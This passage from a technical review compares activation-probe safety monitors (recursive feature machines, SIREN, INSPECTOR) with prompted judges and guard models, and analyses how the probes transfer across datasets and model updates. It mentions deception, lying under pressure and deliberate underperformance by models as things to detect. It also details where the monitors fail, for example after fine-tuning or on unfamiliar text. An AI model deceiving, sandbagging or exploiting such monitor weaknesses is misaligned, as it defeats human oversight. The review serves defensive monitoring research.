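A probe on one layer can use only the information in the reading model's activations at that layer. In Bajwa and Poesio's tests, the best layer for detecting deception was not the best for detecting high-stakes requests, so a single-layer monitor for both would have to use a worse layer for at least one of them. Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety From Within*, trained a linear probe on each layer of Qwen3-4B, using labelled texts from seven public safety datasets. The best layer, near the middle of the model, averaged an F1 of about 79 across the seven, while a classifier that combined the layers averaged 86.7. Some of that gain may come from the combined classifier being a neural network instead of a linear probe, but probably only a small part, because neural networks gained little over linear probes in Oldfield and colleagues'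 single-layer tests.

The simplest way to combine layers is to join their vectors end to end, but the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B would give 131,072 numbers per text. A classifier with so many inputs could fit wrong training labels even more easily than a single-layer probe. Two recent methods therefore shrink each layer's vector before combining the layers. Beaglehole and colleagues keep a few directions from each layer, and Jiao and colleagues keep some of each layer's individual numbers.

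### Recursive feature machines

Daniel Beaglehole, Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan, Enric Boix-Adserà and Mikhail Belkin posted their method as a preprint in February 2025 and published it in *Science* a year later. They train a predictor called a recursive feature machine on the last token's activation at each layer. The predictor scores a new text by how similar its activation is to those of labelled texts, and learns from the labels which differences between activations matter.

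The measure of similarity is the Laplace kernel:

K(x, z) = exp(−√((x − z)ᵀM(x − z)) / h)

Here x and z are the activations of two texts, and K is their similarity, which is 1 when the activations are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart. The number h sets how quickly K falls with distance, and the matrix M sets how much a difference in each direction counts. M starts as the identity matrix, which gives ordinary distance. The algorithm then repeats two steps.

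The first is kernel ridge regression. It writes the score of a text as a weighted sum of its similarities to the n training texts:

f(z) = Σᵢ αᵢ K(z, xᵢ), with α = (S + μI)⁻¹y

S is the table of similarities among the training texts, y holds their labels, and μ keeps the weights small, much as λ does in logistic regression. Solving a system of linear equations gives the weights, so this step needs no iterative training.

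The second step computes the average gradient outer product. The gradient ∇f(xᵢ) lists how much the score of text i would change with a small change in each activation number, and the new M is

M = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ

The new M has large entries for directions along which the score changes steeply and entries near zero for directions that don't affect it. The next round measures distance with this M, so two texts that differ only in irrelevant ways now count as similar.

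Take activations of only two numbers, with h = 1 and μ = 0. One training text is harmful, at (1, 0) with label 1, and the other is harmless, at (0, 0) with label 0. The regression gives them weights of 1.16 and −0.43. A new text at (0.7, 1) then scores

1.16 × 0.352 − 0.43 × 0.295 = 0.28

Its first number is closer to the harmful text's, but its second number makes it dissimilar to both training texts. At the training texts, the score changes only with the first number, at rates of 0.16 and 0.43 (leaving out each text's own term, which has no gradient at that point). The average of their squares is about 0.10, so M becomes 0.10 for the first number and 0 for the second. In the next round the weights are 2.11 and −1.53, and the same text scores 0.69, so a monitor with a threshold of 0.5 would now flag it. The machine learned to ignore the second number because it never varied in the training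 data, which is a risk because that number may matter in other texts.

After the last round, the method takes the top eigenvectors of M, the directions that affect the score most, and scales each to length 1 to get the layer's concept vectors. A linear probe has one direction per layer, while a recursive feature machine can supply several, which helps if harm depends on a combination of properties. The method then measures how far the text's activation lies along each concept vector. With three vectors per layer, for example, 32 layers give 96 numbers instead of 131,072. A second predictor, either linear regression or another recursive feature machine, combines these numbers into the final score.

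The method can work with few examples. Beaglehole and colleagues report using as few as 64 labelled prompts for a concept. MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models* describes finding a "conspiracy theorist" concept from 100 prompts about conspiracies and 100 others. The researchers also steer a model's output towards a concept by adding the concept's vector to the model's activations while it writes. UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* (2026) reports that finding a concept and steering towards it took less than a minute on one graphics card. Successful steering is some evidence that a vector represents the concept rather than just a pattern in the labels. But the researchers point out that a direction can separate two classes without being useful for steering, and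 they regard the connection between separation and steering as an open question.

### Results against GPT-4o

The preprint compares the activation classifiers with GPT-4o prompted as a judge. For each benchmark, the table shows the best activation-based score and the scores from prompting the same reading model and GPT-4o. The reading model is Llama-3.1-8B in the first two rows and Llama-3.3-70B in the others.

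| Benchmark | Measure | Activations | Reading model, asked | GPT-4o, asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval (invented answers) | Accuracy | 93.8 | 60.0 | 65.2 |
| FAVA (passages with errors) | Accuracy | 68.4 | 54.3 | 66.9 |
| TruthGen (true and false statements) | F1 | 90.9 | 89.2 | 89.9 |
| ToxicChat (user prompts) | F1 | 75.4 | 58.8 | 54.4 |
| AgentHarm (tasks for AI agents) | F1 | 85.0 | 42.6 | 12.7 |

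Combining layers accounts for only a small part of the HaluEval result, since logistic regression on the best single layer already reached 92.8. On TruthGen and AgentHarm, the top score came from a recursive feature machine on a single layer. Combining layers helped more on ToxicChat, where it raised the best F1 from 64.8 to 72.9 with Llama-3.1-8B as the reader and from 73.4 to 75.4 with the 70-billion-parameter model. The best ToxicChat classifier used linear regression at both stages, so the gain there came from combining layers and not from the recursive feature machine.

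Two of the leads over GPT-4o are too small to show a real advantage. The FAVA test set has only 100 passages, the error margins are three to four points, and GPT-4o's F1 was slightly higher (66.0 to 65.2). On TruthGen, the lead is one point, and it comes from the best of 27 results (nine classifiers on each of three reading models). With Llama-3.1-8B as the reader, the best classifier scored 89.0, just below GPT-4o. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote many of TruthGen's statements, which Beaglehole and colleagues note may help GPT-4o. Those statements also test whether the Llama readers can judge text written by other models.

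The larger leads have problems too. The preprint lists identical accuracy, F1 and error margins for GPT-4o on two HaluEval tasks, so at least one set of figures is probably a copying error, and it could be the one in the table. On AgentHarm, GPT-4o's F1 is only 12.7. A judge that flagged everything would score higher even if only 7 percent of the tasks were harmful. The wording of the question, or refusals to answer it, probably explains more of GPT-4o's low score than an inability to recognise harm.

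ToxicChat-T5-Large, a text-only language model that ToxicChat's creators fine-tuned on the dataset's labelled examples, scored 77.2 on the benchmark, higher than every activation classifier. Labelled examples alone could therefore explain the activation classifiers' lead over GPT-4o on this benchmark.

### SIREN

SIREN, a method from Jiao and colleagues, selects individual numbers from each layer instead of directions. It feeds these numbers, which the researchers call safety neurons, into one classifier.

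For each text, SIREN records the residual stream and the output of the feedforward step in every layer, and averages them over all tokens. It then trains a logistic probe on each layer with an L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the weights instead of their squares:

loss = cross-entropy + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|

A squared penalty pulls less on a weight as the weight shrinks. An L1 penalty keeps pulling with the same strength, so weights that contribute little end up at exactly zero. Each remaining weight gets a share of the total:

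ŵⱼ = |wⱼ| / Σₖ |wₖ|

SIREN ranks the numbers by share and keeps the fewest whose shares add up to more than a threshold η. If five numbers have shares of 0.40, 0.25, 0.15, 0.12 and 0.08 and η is 0.6, it keeps the first two. The ranking makes sense only if the activation numbers are standardised or already vary on similar scales.

Most of the numbers can be dropped with little effect on F1. On Llama-3.2-1B, setting η to 0.6 kept 571 of about 32,700 numbers and gave an average F1 of 84.0, compared with 85.8 when keeping 4,214 and 85.7 when keeping all of them.

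The next step gives each layer a weight based on fₗ, the F1 of its probe on validation data:

αₗ = (fₗ − f_min) / (f_max − f_min)

The best layer gets a weight of 1 and the worst gets 0, which removes it. If three layers score 70, 76 and 79, their weights are 0, 0.67 and 1. SIREN multiplies each selected number by its layer's weight, joins the results into one vector and passes it to a neural network with two or three hidden layers. On Qwen3-4B, SIREN has 14 million trainable parameters.

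Compared with treating all layers equally, the layer weights raise the average F1 by about 1.3 points for each of the two smallest reading models. Nearly half of this gain comes from one benchmark, OpenAI Moderation, where F1 rises by 3.8 and 4.5 points. The small effect elsewhere is unsurprising, since the neural network can rescale its inputs during training.

Averaging over tokens or using only the last one discards information about where in the text the evidence appeared. *Detecting LLM Misbehaviors from the Inside Out*, by ffabffrasca, describes an alternative, ACT-ViT, which treats the whole grid of layers and tokens like an image and passes it to a vision transformer, a neural network built for images. ACT-ViT outperformed probes on hallucination datasets for three language models.

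### SIREN against guard models

Jiao and colleagues compare SIREN with guard models fine-tuned from the same base models that SIREN reads, so differences between base models do not affect the comparison. They report macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless texts, which is not directly comparable with the ordinary F1 scores in other papers.

| Benchmark | SIREN on Qwen3-4B | Qwen3Guard-4B | SIREN on Llama-3.1-8B | Llama Guard 3 8B |
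|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 83.5 | 84.9 | 83.1 | 72.2 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 91.2 | 78.3 | 92.0 | 85.3 |
| Aegis | 82.9 | 78.2 | 82.9 | 67.1 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 83.4 | 82.5 | 82.9 | 78.0 |
| WildGuard | 88.3 | 90.6 | 86.7 | 81.3 |
| SafeRLHF | 93.2 | 89.2 | 92.5 | 86.2 |
| BeaverTails | 84.3 | 80.1 | 83.8 | 68.8 |
| Average | 86.7 | 83.4 | 86.3 | 77.0 |

SIREN beats Llama Guard on every benchmark, but Qwen3Guard beats SIREN on ToxicChat and WildGuard. The 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard also beats SIREN on those two benchmarks when SIREN uses the matching base model. SIREN's average lead over Qwen3Guard-4B is 3.3 points, or 1.7 without the OpenAI Moderation benchmark. SIREN leads Qwen3Guard by about four points on SafeRLHF and BeaverTails, which are the closest to output monitoring because they pair questions with model-written answers.

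These results do not show that activations are better than text, because SIREN and the guards were trained differently. SIREN learned from 236,528 labelled texts from the same seven collections that supplied the tests, while the guards applied definitions of harm learned in their own training. The collections define harm differently, so a classifier trained on each collection's labels has an advantage over one with a single fixed policy, even if it extracts no more information from the texts.

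The error patterns fit this explanation. Qwen3Guard-0.6B caught 95 percent of the harmful texts in SafeRLHF but only 63 percent in Aegis, while SIREN's precision and recall stayed close to each other on every benchmark. Jiao and colleagues conclude that general-purpose models contain a consistent concept of harm, which safety fine-tuning can distort. But one would also expect balanced errors from a classifier trained on examples from each collection. Even if a guard applied one policy consistently, its error rates would vary between collections whose labels used different standards for harm.

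In an appendix experiment that helps separate these explanations, Jiao and colleagues ran SIREN on the guard models' own activations. The average score rose from 83.4 to 87.6 for Qwen3Guard-4B and from 77.0 to 87.1 for Llama Guard 3 8B. The guards' activations therefore contained information that could reproduce the benchmarks' labels more closely than their written verdicts did. SIREN scored only 0.9 and 0.8 points higher on the guards' activations than on those of the ordinary models, so a developer who has labelled data gains little by choosing a guard over a general model as the reader.

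The labels alone cannot explain the combined classifier's performance, because the single-layer probes on Qwen3-4B learned from the same data and still scored about four points below Qwen3Guard-4B. The paper does not fine-tune a guard or an ordinary text classifier on the same 236,528 texts, which would be necessary to measure what the activations contribute. It also uses a single random seed for all experiments, so differences of a point or less may be due to chance.

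### Fairer tests and newer judges

Giving the probes and the text-based monitors the same examples is the simplest way to make such a comparison fair. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (2025) does this for a different task, predicting from a model's written reasoning whether its final answer will be safe. The text-based monitors include fine-tuned classifiers, human annotators, and language models that receive the probes' training examples in their prompts. The researchers also tried o4-mini, a model that reasons before it answers. Linear probes on the activations predicted more reliably than the text-based monitors. At least in that setting, then, the probes kept their advantage when the text monitors also had labelled data. However, the probes read the writing model's own activations before the answer existed, and these may contain information about the answer that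 no other reader could recover from the text.

GPT-4o is a poor proxy for a current judge, since it dates from 2024 and Beaglehole and colleagues only prompted it. Jiao and colleagues tested no large general-purpose judge. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues compared probes with a newer judge, GPT-5.2. They built nine tasks in which monitors analyse a model's reasoning, for example to predict the model's later actions or detect that someone has intervened in the reasoning. Probes often did better than language-model judges, whether or not the judges' prompts included examples.

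A classifier based on word frequencies, which uses no activations, often beat those judges too, so training on labelled examples can be enough to beat a strong prompted judge on these tasks. The researchers chose tasks on which GPT-5.2 fell short on unfamiliar data, so the results show only that probes can beat strong judges on some tasks. Recognising openly harmful replies is a more familiar task for a large model, and its results there could be quite different.

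### Reasoning written by other models

One of SIREN's tests avoids the problem of training on the benchmark by using Think, a collection that Qwen3Guard's developers made only for testing. They gave harmful prompts to three reasoning models: a version of Llama 3 trained on DeepSeek's outputs, Qwen3 and GLM-4. Human annotators then marked where the reasoning became unsafe. SIREN's training data contained no reasoning traces.

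SIREN scored higher than the guard models on the traces of all three writing models. For readers with 8 billion parameters, the average lead was 11.2 points of F1. This was larger than its lead on the familiar benchmarks, although SIREN no longer benefited from training data that matched the test data. Llama Guard 3 1B fell to chance level, while SIREN on Llama-3.2-1B, the same base model, still worked. Every trace began with a harmful prompt, so recognising a harmful topic should not be enough to score well.

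This is the best evidence for SIREN as a cross-model monitor. Some reading models share a family with a writing model, but the Llama and Qwen readers also worked on text from GLM-4, which belongs to neither family. The test is still not entirely even. Llama Guard's developers trained it to judge prompts and replies, so long reasoning was an unfamiliar format for it too. A reasoning trace can discuss a dangerous request at length before refusing it, and a guard's definition of harm may not specify how to treat that.

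### How small the reading model can be

SIREN's accuracy hardly depends on the size of the reader. Its average F1 was 85.6 with Qwen3-0.6B, 85.7 with Llama-3.2-1B, 86.7 with Qwen3-4B and 86.3 with Llama-3.1-8B. Even the smallest reader scored higher than Qwen3Guard-4B, though the same reservation about training data applies. Size made more difference in Beaglehole and colleagues' results. Going from Llama-3.1-8B to Llama-3.3-70B, which is almost nine times as large, improved the best F1 by 1.9 points on TruthGen, 2.5 on ToxicChat and 3.5 on AgentHarm.

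Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose that small readers can do so well because judging a text takes much less capability than writing one, and because small models often have the relevant information in their activations even if they express it badly in words. To test this, they built INSPECTOR, which uses a small model's activations to predict the scores a large judge would give.

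In the INSPECTOR experiment, Llama-3-8B wrote solutions to mathematics and science problems. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, scored each solution from 1 to 5 for logic, factual accuracy, fluency, informativeness and consistency with the problem. The small reading models received the same solutions and scoring instructions, which makes this a form of prompted probing. INSPECTOR compresses each layer's activations to 50 numbers, adds a few summary statistics and ranks the layers by how well they predict DeepSeek's scores. It starts with the best layer and adds others from the top five only if they improve the prediction.

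The readers had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. INSPECTOR reached an F1 of roughly 80 to 90 percent when separating solutions that scored 4 or 5 from the rest, and 50 to 60 percent when predicting the exact score. On most tasks, both results were more than 20 points higher than those from prompting the same small model for a score. The training sets typically had fewer than 100 solutions for each score level. Larger readers were not always better. For fluency on one set of mathematics problems, Llama-3.2-1B reached 96.3 percent and Llama-3.1-8B reached 92.7 percent.

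Li, Zhang and colleagues used coarse judgments from Qwen3-1.7B's activations to rank solutions by quality, then trained another model on the top-ranked ones. That model performed about as well as it did when DeepSeek-V3 ranked the solutions. For safety monitoring, this supports using a small reader as a first filter and leaving finer distinctions to a stronger model.

INSPECTOR measures quality rather than harm, though, and its labels are scores from another model, DeepSeek. A classifier that reproduced those scores perfectly would also reproduce DeepSeek's mistakes. A small model that can judge school mathematics or recognise abuse may still be unable to detect a subtle error in a chemical procedure. If a reading model lacks the knowledge to distinguish a harmful answer from a harmless one, a better classifier cannot extract that knowledge from its activations.

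Small readers also take little enough compute that several can be used together. Jiao and colleagues trained another network to combine SIREN's outputs from several reading models. The best combination, Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-1B, averaged an F1 of 87.7, one point above the best single reader. Adding Llama-3.1-8B to those three lowered the score to 87.4, and every pair that included it did worse than Llama-3.1-8B alone.

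The results for pairs do not support the researchers' suggestion that models from different families complement each other. The two same-family pairs averaged 86.4 and the four mixed pairs about 86.1. With such small differences and only one random seed, the case for adding more readers is weak.

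## How detection carries over to new domains and new reading models

Most of the scores so far come from tests on the same datasets used for training, with exceptions such as SIREN's results on reasoning traces. A deployed monitor has to score text from other sources. Its developer may also want to replace the reading model with a newer one, and the probe would then receive the new model's activations. A probe that handles new subject matter well can still fail on a new reading model.

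### From synthetic conversations to real ones

McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to detect high-stakes situations on about 8,000 synthetic texts, then tested them on six datasets from other sources. Their best type of probe averaged an AUROC of about 0.916, which is the most encouraging result on new subject matter.

GPT-4o wrote the training texts in pairs. It first described two situations with the same topic, the same kinds of people and similar lengths, one high-stakes and one not. In one pair, a teacher and her students find a chemical plant dumping waste into the sea, while another teacher's class runs a composting project. GPT-4o then wrote a message for each situation, keeping the two as similar as it could. Tone, length, style and language varied from pair to pair. The researchers discarded ambiguous texts and many texts with words that gave the label away, such as "minor" or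 "trivial". Wording was still a strong cue, as the paper reports that a bag-of-words (word-count) classifier reached 88.9 percent accuracy on the training data.

The test datasets contain conversations with an assistant, tool-use dialogues, medical reports, doctor-patient dialogues, social media posts about mental health, and prompts meant to provoke harmful replies. Their average lengths range from 23 to 804 tokens, compared with 99 for the synthetic training texts. A word-frequency classifier trained on the same synthetic texts did far worse than the probe on these datasets, so the probe must have used more than vocabulary.

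Fine-tuned language models are a fair comparison because they learned from the same texts as the probe. Llama-3.1-8B did somewhat better than the probe, and Gemma-3-12B did worse. Llama-3.3-70B, prompted as a judge, also did better, though the paper gives its mean AUROC as 0.929 in one place and 0.970 in another.

The test was easier than real use in some ways. GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, so the probes may have learned what GPT-4o labels as high stakes, although human reviewers agreed with its labels in 87 percent of the cases they checked. The researchers also removed test texts that GPT-4o rated as ambiguous, and they used parts of four of the datasets to choose the type of probe. Only two datasets were not used in development. On the one made up of prompts meant to provoke harm, the probes beat every text-based monitor except Llama-3.3-70B. On the other, made up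 of mental health posts, they did worse than nearly all of those monitors, and the researchers do not know why.

Adding just 32 labelled examples from the new source improved the probe, and with more it outperformed the prompted Llama-3.3-70B.

### Probes that detect the form of a request

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, got almost the opposite result for malicious prompts. They trained each classifier on the last token's activation in the final layer, using at most 500 texts from one harmful source and at most 500 from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. The table gives accuracy in percent on held-out texts from the training sources and on three unfamiliar datasets. HarmBench, like AdvBench, is a collection of harmful requests, and Dolly is another collection of ordinary instructions.

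| Reading model | Harmful training source | Familiar sources | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTails | 99.5 | 86.0 | 29.0 | 41.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 94.2 | 7.5 | 15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | BeaverTails | 99.6 | 87.6 | 21.0 | 36.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 94.8 | 2.5 | 6.9 |

HarmBench contains only harmful texts, so accuracy on it is the share of texts caught, and the last probe missed 97.5 percent of them. Grammar is a likely reason. The two harmful training sources consist mostly of questions, while Alpaca, HarmBench and AdvBench consist mostly of instructions. A probe can do well on such training data by treating questions as harmful and instructions as harmless.

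A controlled experiment supports this kind of explanation. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in each request but keep its structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A Llama-3.1-8B classifier, trained on AdvBench and Alpaca, scored 99.5 percent on the original requests but only 20.6 percent on the cleaned ones, because it flagged the rest as harmful. When GPT-4o rephrased the cleaned requests without changing their meaning, accuracy rose to 96.0 percent. The requests were harmless both before and after the rephrasing, so the classifier must have been reacting to their form.

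Individual words also caused false alarms. The XSTest prompt set includes harmless questions with alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", and the classifiers flagged 40 to 80 percent of them. Using an earlier layer or a different classifier did not solve the problem.

Wang and colleagues conclude from this that probes learn superficial patterns instead of harmfulness. Their experiments show this only for probes trained on such narrow data. Hardly any of the harmless training text had the form of an AdvBench request, so the classifier could separate the two without learning what makes such a request harmful. Schwarz's probes had the same weakness until they were trained on matched pairs.

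Two of Wang and colleagues' other arguments are weaker. A naive Bayes classifier using only counts of words and short phrases scored between 84 and 100 percent on familiar data. Wording is therefore enough to separate the datasets, but a probe could score as well without relying on it. The reading models also classified at least 96.5 percent of the original requests correctly when asked directly. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the models understand harmfulness and the probes fail to use that understanding, but the test did not include the cleaned requests.

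### Holding out whole datasets

Researchers usually test a probe by splitting each dataset at random into training and test sets. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much this inflates the scores of probes for malicious prompts. The benchmark has 18 public datasets with 105,000 prompts, covering harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and ordinary use. With random splits, a logistic probe on Llama-3.1-8B reached an AUROC of 0.996. When Fomin trained on all but one dataset and tested on the one left out, repeating this for each dataset, the AUROC over all the held-out prompts was 0.912.

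The loss varied greatly between datasets. The table shows accuracy in percent for the six datasets that have an official test split. Its two columns use different samples of each dataset.

| Dataset | Share malicious | Same source in training | Source held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | 100 | 99.5 | 79.4 |
| Jayavibhav | 50 | 94.5 | 69.1 |
| Qualifire | 40 | 95.8 | 77.8 |
| Enron emails | 0 | 99.2 | 82.6 |
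| Safeguard | 30 | 97.9 | 96.7 |
| Deepset | 37 | 80.2 | 77.7 |

Random splits inflate scores because a probe can identify the dataset instead of the attack. Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so recognising an Enron email is enough to label it correctly. Fomin trained a classifier to identify a prompt's source from the same kind of activations, and it was right 89.1 percent of the time.

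Part of the drop may come from shifts in the scores between datasets rather than lost information. A different probe scores each held-out dataset, and the combined AUROC compares scores across datasets. Such shifts can also affect accuracy at a fixed threshold. A probe could therefore rank the prompts within a dataset well and still do poorly on both measures.

Fomin tried seven standard remedies, including giving some training examples more weight and removing the directions that identify the dataset. The best raised average accuracy by 0.7 points. Removing the dataset directions lowered it by 1.75 points, which suggests that these directions also carry some information about harm. Using a neural network, a more flexible classifier than the linear probe, did not help either. On Llama-3.1-8B, its average accuracy was close to the linear probe's, but its AUROC on the held-out datasets was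 only 0.841.

The gap between the two ways of testing was 8.0 points for Gemma-3-27B and 8.4 for Llama-3.1-8B, but 15.4 for the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 and 16.5 for the 2-billion-parameter version. Small reading models did well in SIREN's tests, but these were mostly on familiar collections. Fomin's results suggest that small reading models may lose more accuracy on unfamiliar text than larger ones do, though the two small models also belong to a different family from the others.

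Llama Guard, a guard model, caught 97.4 percent of plainly harmful requests, while the probe caught 64.7 percent. Their false-positive rates on harmless prompts were similar, at 3.0 and 3.7 percent. The probe did better on jailbreaks (59.5 percent to 28.9) and on instructions hidden in emails and other documents (53.1 to 27.4). The comparison on plainly harmful requests is probably the most relevant to a monitor that checks replies for harmful content.

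The classification question that David and Fomin add after the prompt recovers some of the lost accuracy. It raised the AUROC for 22 of 27 combinations of reading model and held-out dataset, and it tended to help most where the probe had done worst. On HarmBench, for example, the score with Llama-3.1-8B rose from 81 to 91. But some large drops don't show up in the averages. The request to read carefully hardly changed Llama's average but lowered its score on Mosscap from 83 to 63.

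### One probe for a broad concept

A probe that detects one form of deception can miss another. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes on pairs of inputs with the same factual statement but different system prompts, one telling Gemma-2-9B to be honest and the other telling it to deceive. They tested the probes on ten datasets of Gemma's own honest and deceptive answers, so the probes read activations from the same model that wrote the answers.

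The standard pair of prompts gave a mean AUROC of 0.689. The researchers wrote 57 other pairs, some about particular kinds of deception such as bluffing, concealment or lying under pressure. The best single probe averaged 0.721, but choosing the best specialised probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797. On one part of MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie about facts they know, the standard probe scored 0.374, which is worse than guessing, because it tended to give honest answers higher scores than lies. The probe for lying under pressure scored 0.697.

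The figure of 0.797 overestimates performance in use, because the researchers used the test labels to pick each winning probe, and the best of many probes will do well partly by luck. They present it as an upper limit. But the choice of prompts clearly matters, accounting for 70.6 percent of the variation in performance across 2,000 probes, compared with 2.7 percent for the choice of layer. Natarajan and colleagues therefore advise organisations to decide which kind of deception worries them and train a probe for it.

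Probes trained on part of a dataset and tested on the rest scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. These probes may have learned shortcuts, as Fomin's did, but the result is also consistent with the activations containing the information needed for detection and the transferred probe reading the wrong part of them.

Yoo and Skapars (2026) tested this idea more directly in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They trained a probe on role-playing scenarios with Llama-3.1-8B. It scored 0.874 and 0.706 on two insider-trading tests and 0.606 on answers in which the model may deliberately underperform. Probes with access to labels from the new tests scored between 0.869 and 0.950.

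They then split the activations into 100 principal components, the directions along which the training activations vary most, and searched for components that would let a probe trained only on role-playing transfer to the new tests. Between 8 and 15 components were enough to raise the two lower scores by more than 0.2. This search used labels from the new tests, which a developer facing an unknown kind of deception would not have. When a language model instead chose components from descriptions of what they seemed to represent, without those labels, one score rose from 0.706 to 0.881, but the other rose only from 0.606 to 0.662.

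Splitting a concept into narrow parts does not make detection carry over to new domains without good training data. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) divided harmfulness into 55 kinds, such as employment scams, weapons and racial hatred, and trained a probe for each on Llama-3.1-8B. Each probe learned from only ten harmful prompts and ten Alpaca instructions. Mean accuracy was 0.90 on held-out data of the same type, but 0.65 on a set of 100 HarmBench requests and 100 school mathematics problems, where a text counted as harmful if any of the 55 probes flagged it. For probes on the residual stream, accuracy fell from 0.89 to 0.60.

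The two accuracies are for different tasks, one using single probes and the other using all of them together, and the lower averages appear to include poorly performing early and late layers. Even so, the task should have been easy, because mathematics problems look nothing like harmful requests. The residual-stream probes classified most of the mathematics problems correctly but missed many of the harmful requests, even though one alarm out of 55 would have been enough. Individual scores also suggest that the probes had learned accidental features of their few examples. In one layer, the weapons probe scored "the" at 0.94 and "Halifax" at 0.93.

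### What the training data needs

McKenzie and colleagues trained on texts that covered many topics, styles and lengths, and they matched each high-stakes text with a similar low-stakes one. Wang and colleagues used data that was neither varied nor matched in this way, and their probes failed badly.

Other studies had only one of these two properties. Fomin's probes learned from many sources, but most of these were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so the variety did not stop the probes from using the source as a clue. XSTest pairs harmless prompts with harmful ones that use the same alarming words, but it has only 450 prompts, all written to the same design. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Marios Tsatsos, an independent researcher, trained probes on XSTest and tested them on types of prompt they had not seen, where they scored 0.878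 to 0.931. The same probes produced the lower OR-Bench scores given earlier, on prompts written by other people.

The comparison suggests that a probe needs both variety and matching, but it cannot prove this, because the studies also differ in the concept, the tokens they read and the difficulty of their tests. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) compares three concepts (high-stakes situations, harmful replies and instruction following) using the same type of probe and the same method of generating data. It attributes the amount of data a probe needs to coverage rather than difficulty. It also cites a 2024 study in which truthfulness probes did as well with 10 examples from each dataset as with 800, so more examples of the same kind may add little.

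Harmful and harmless examples can match in topic while the harmful ones are always longer or more formal, so length and wording need a separate check. McKenzie and colleagues trained a probe on one tone, language, style or length and tested it on the others, and accuracy hardly changed. The probe therefore did not depend on these four features, but the test used only synthetic data, so it did not cover features that GPT-4o never varied.

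Detection also carries over less well when a concept covers cases that have little in common. "High-stakes" is broad, but many of its cases share signs such as danger, urgency or serious consequences. Cases of deception have less in common. A bluff in a game and a false answer given under pressure may share neither topic nor wording, and probe results from Natarajan and colleagues suggest that their activations differ too.

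### Moving a probe to a successor of its reading model

A probe's weights are fitted to the activations of one model. Another reading model may have activation vectors of a different length, and even if the lengths match, the thousandth number in one model has no particular relation to the thousandth in the other. Models fine-tuned from the same base are an exception, because fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights and may leave much of its internal organisation in place.

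Tsatsos trained probes on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. The successors were the developer's own chat model and a distilled reasoning model trained on 800,000 examples curated with a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. Moving the probe to a successor changed its AUROC by between −0.011 and +0.027 on XSTest and between −0.015 and +0.053 on OR-Bench.

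The probes kept working even though the activations had moved. In each model, Tsatsos computed the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one. Between base and successor, this direction turned by 17 to 35 degrees. To see what such a turn should cost, suppose that the scores of safe and unsafe prompts form two bell curves of equal width, with their centres d standard deviations apart. Then

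AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. If the turn were the only thing that mattered, a turn of θ would shrink d to d cos θ. A probe trained directly on the distilled Llama scored 0.930, which corresponds to a d of 2.09. The direction had turned by 35.1 degrees, so d should shrink to 1.71 and the AUROC to 0.886. The transferred probe scored 0.897, slightly better than this.

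Moving activations at right angles to a probe's weight vector does not change the probe's score. Some of the rotation is probably in such directions, so the angle is a poor guide to whether a probe still works.

The comparison with the base model slightly overstates how well the probes transfer, because the successors' activations separate the two classes more cleanly. A probe trained on the successor itself beat the transferred one in all eight cases, by 0.006 to 0.033. That gap is still small, given that transfer avoids training a new probe.

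Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found much larger losses after lighter changes. Duan trained probes for four tasks on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, froze them, and updated the models in twelve ways. After quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, at most 3.3 percent of the probes lost 0.05 or more of AUROC. After fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, 43 percent lost that much. After QLoRA, which combines quantisation and LoRA, 54 percent did.

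The share of probes with such a loss varied widely by task. Counting all updates, it was 57 percent for probes that detected personal information, 36 percent for harmful prompts, 21 percent for high-stakes situations, and 8 percent for separating XSTest's safe and unsafe prompts. Tsatsos also used XSTest, so the two studies disagree less than their headline results suggest. The choice of layer probably explains some of the remaining difference. Tsatsos picked the layer that worked best on the training data, while Duan tested six fixed layers, and many of the failures were concentrated in particular combinations of task and layer.

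After fine-tuning, Duan's harmful-prompt probes lost a median of only 0.024 in AUROC, but their median recall at a false-positive rate of 1 percent fell by 10 points. Realigning the updated model's activations, without any new labels, fixed all 111 failures in Duan's repair test. This suggests that fine-tuning had moved the information the probes use without erasing it.

A cross-model monitor can largely avoid these losses. Its developer can keep the old reading model when the writing model changes, so the probe still receives activations from the model it was trained on. This isn't possible for a monitor that reads the writing model's own activations. Even with the old reading model, a new writing model may produce different texts, in which case the problem of unfamiliar sources returns.

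### Harmless text that sounds dangerous

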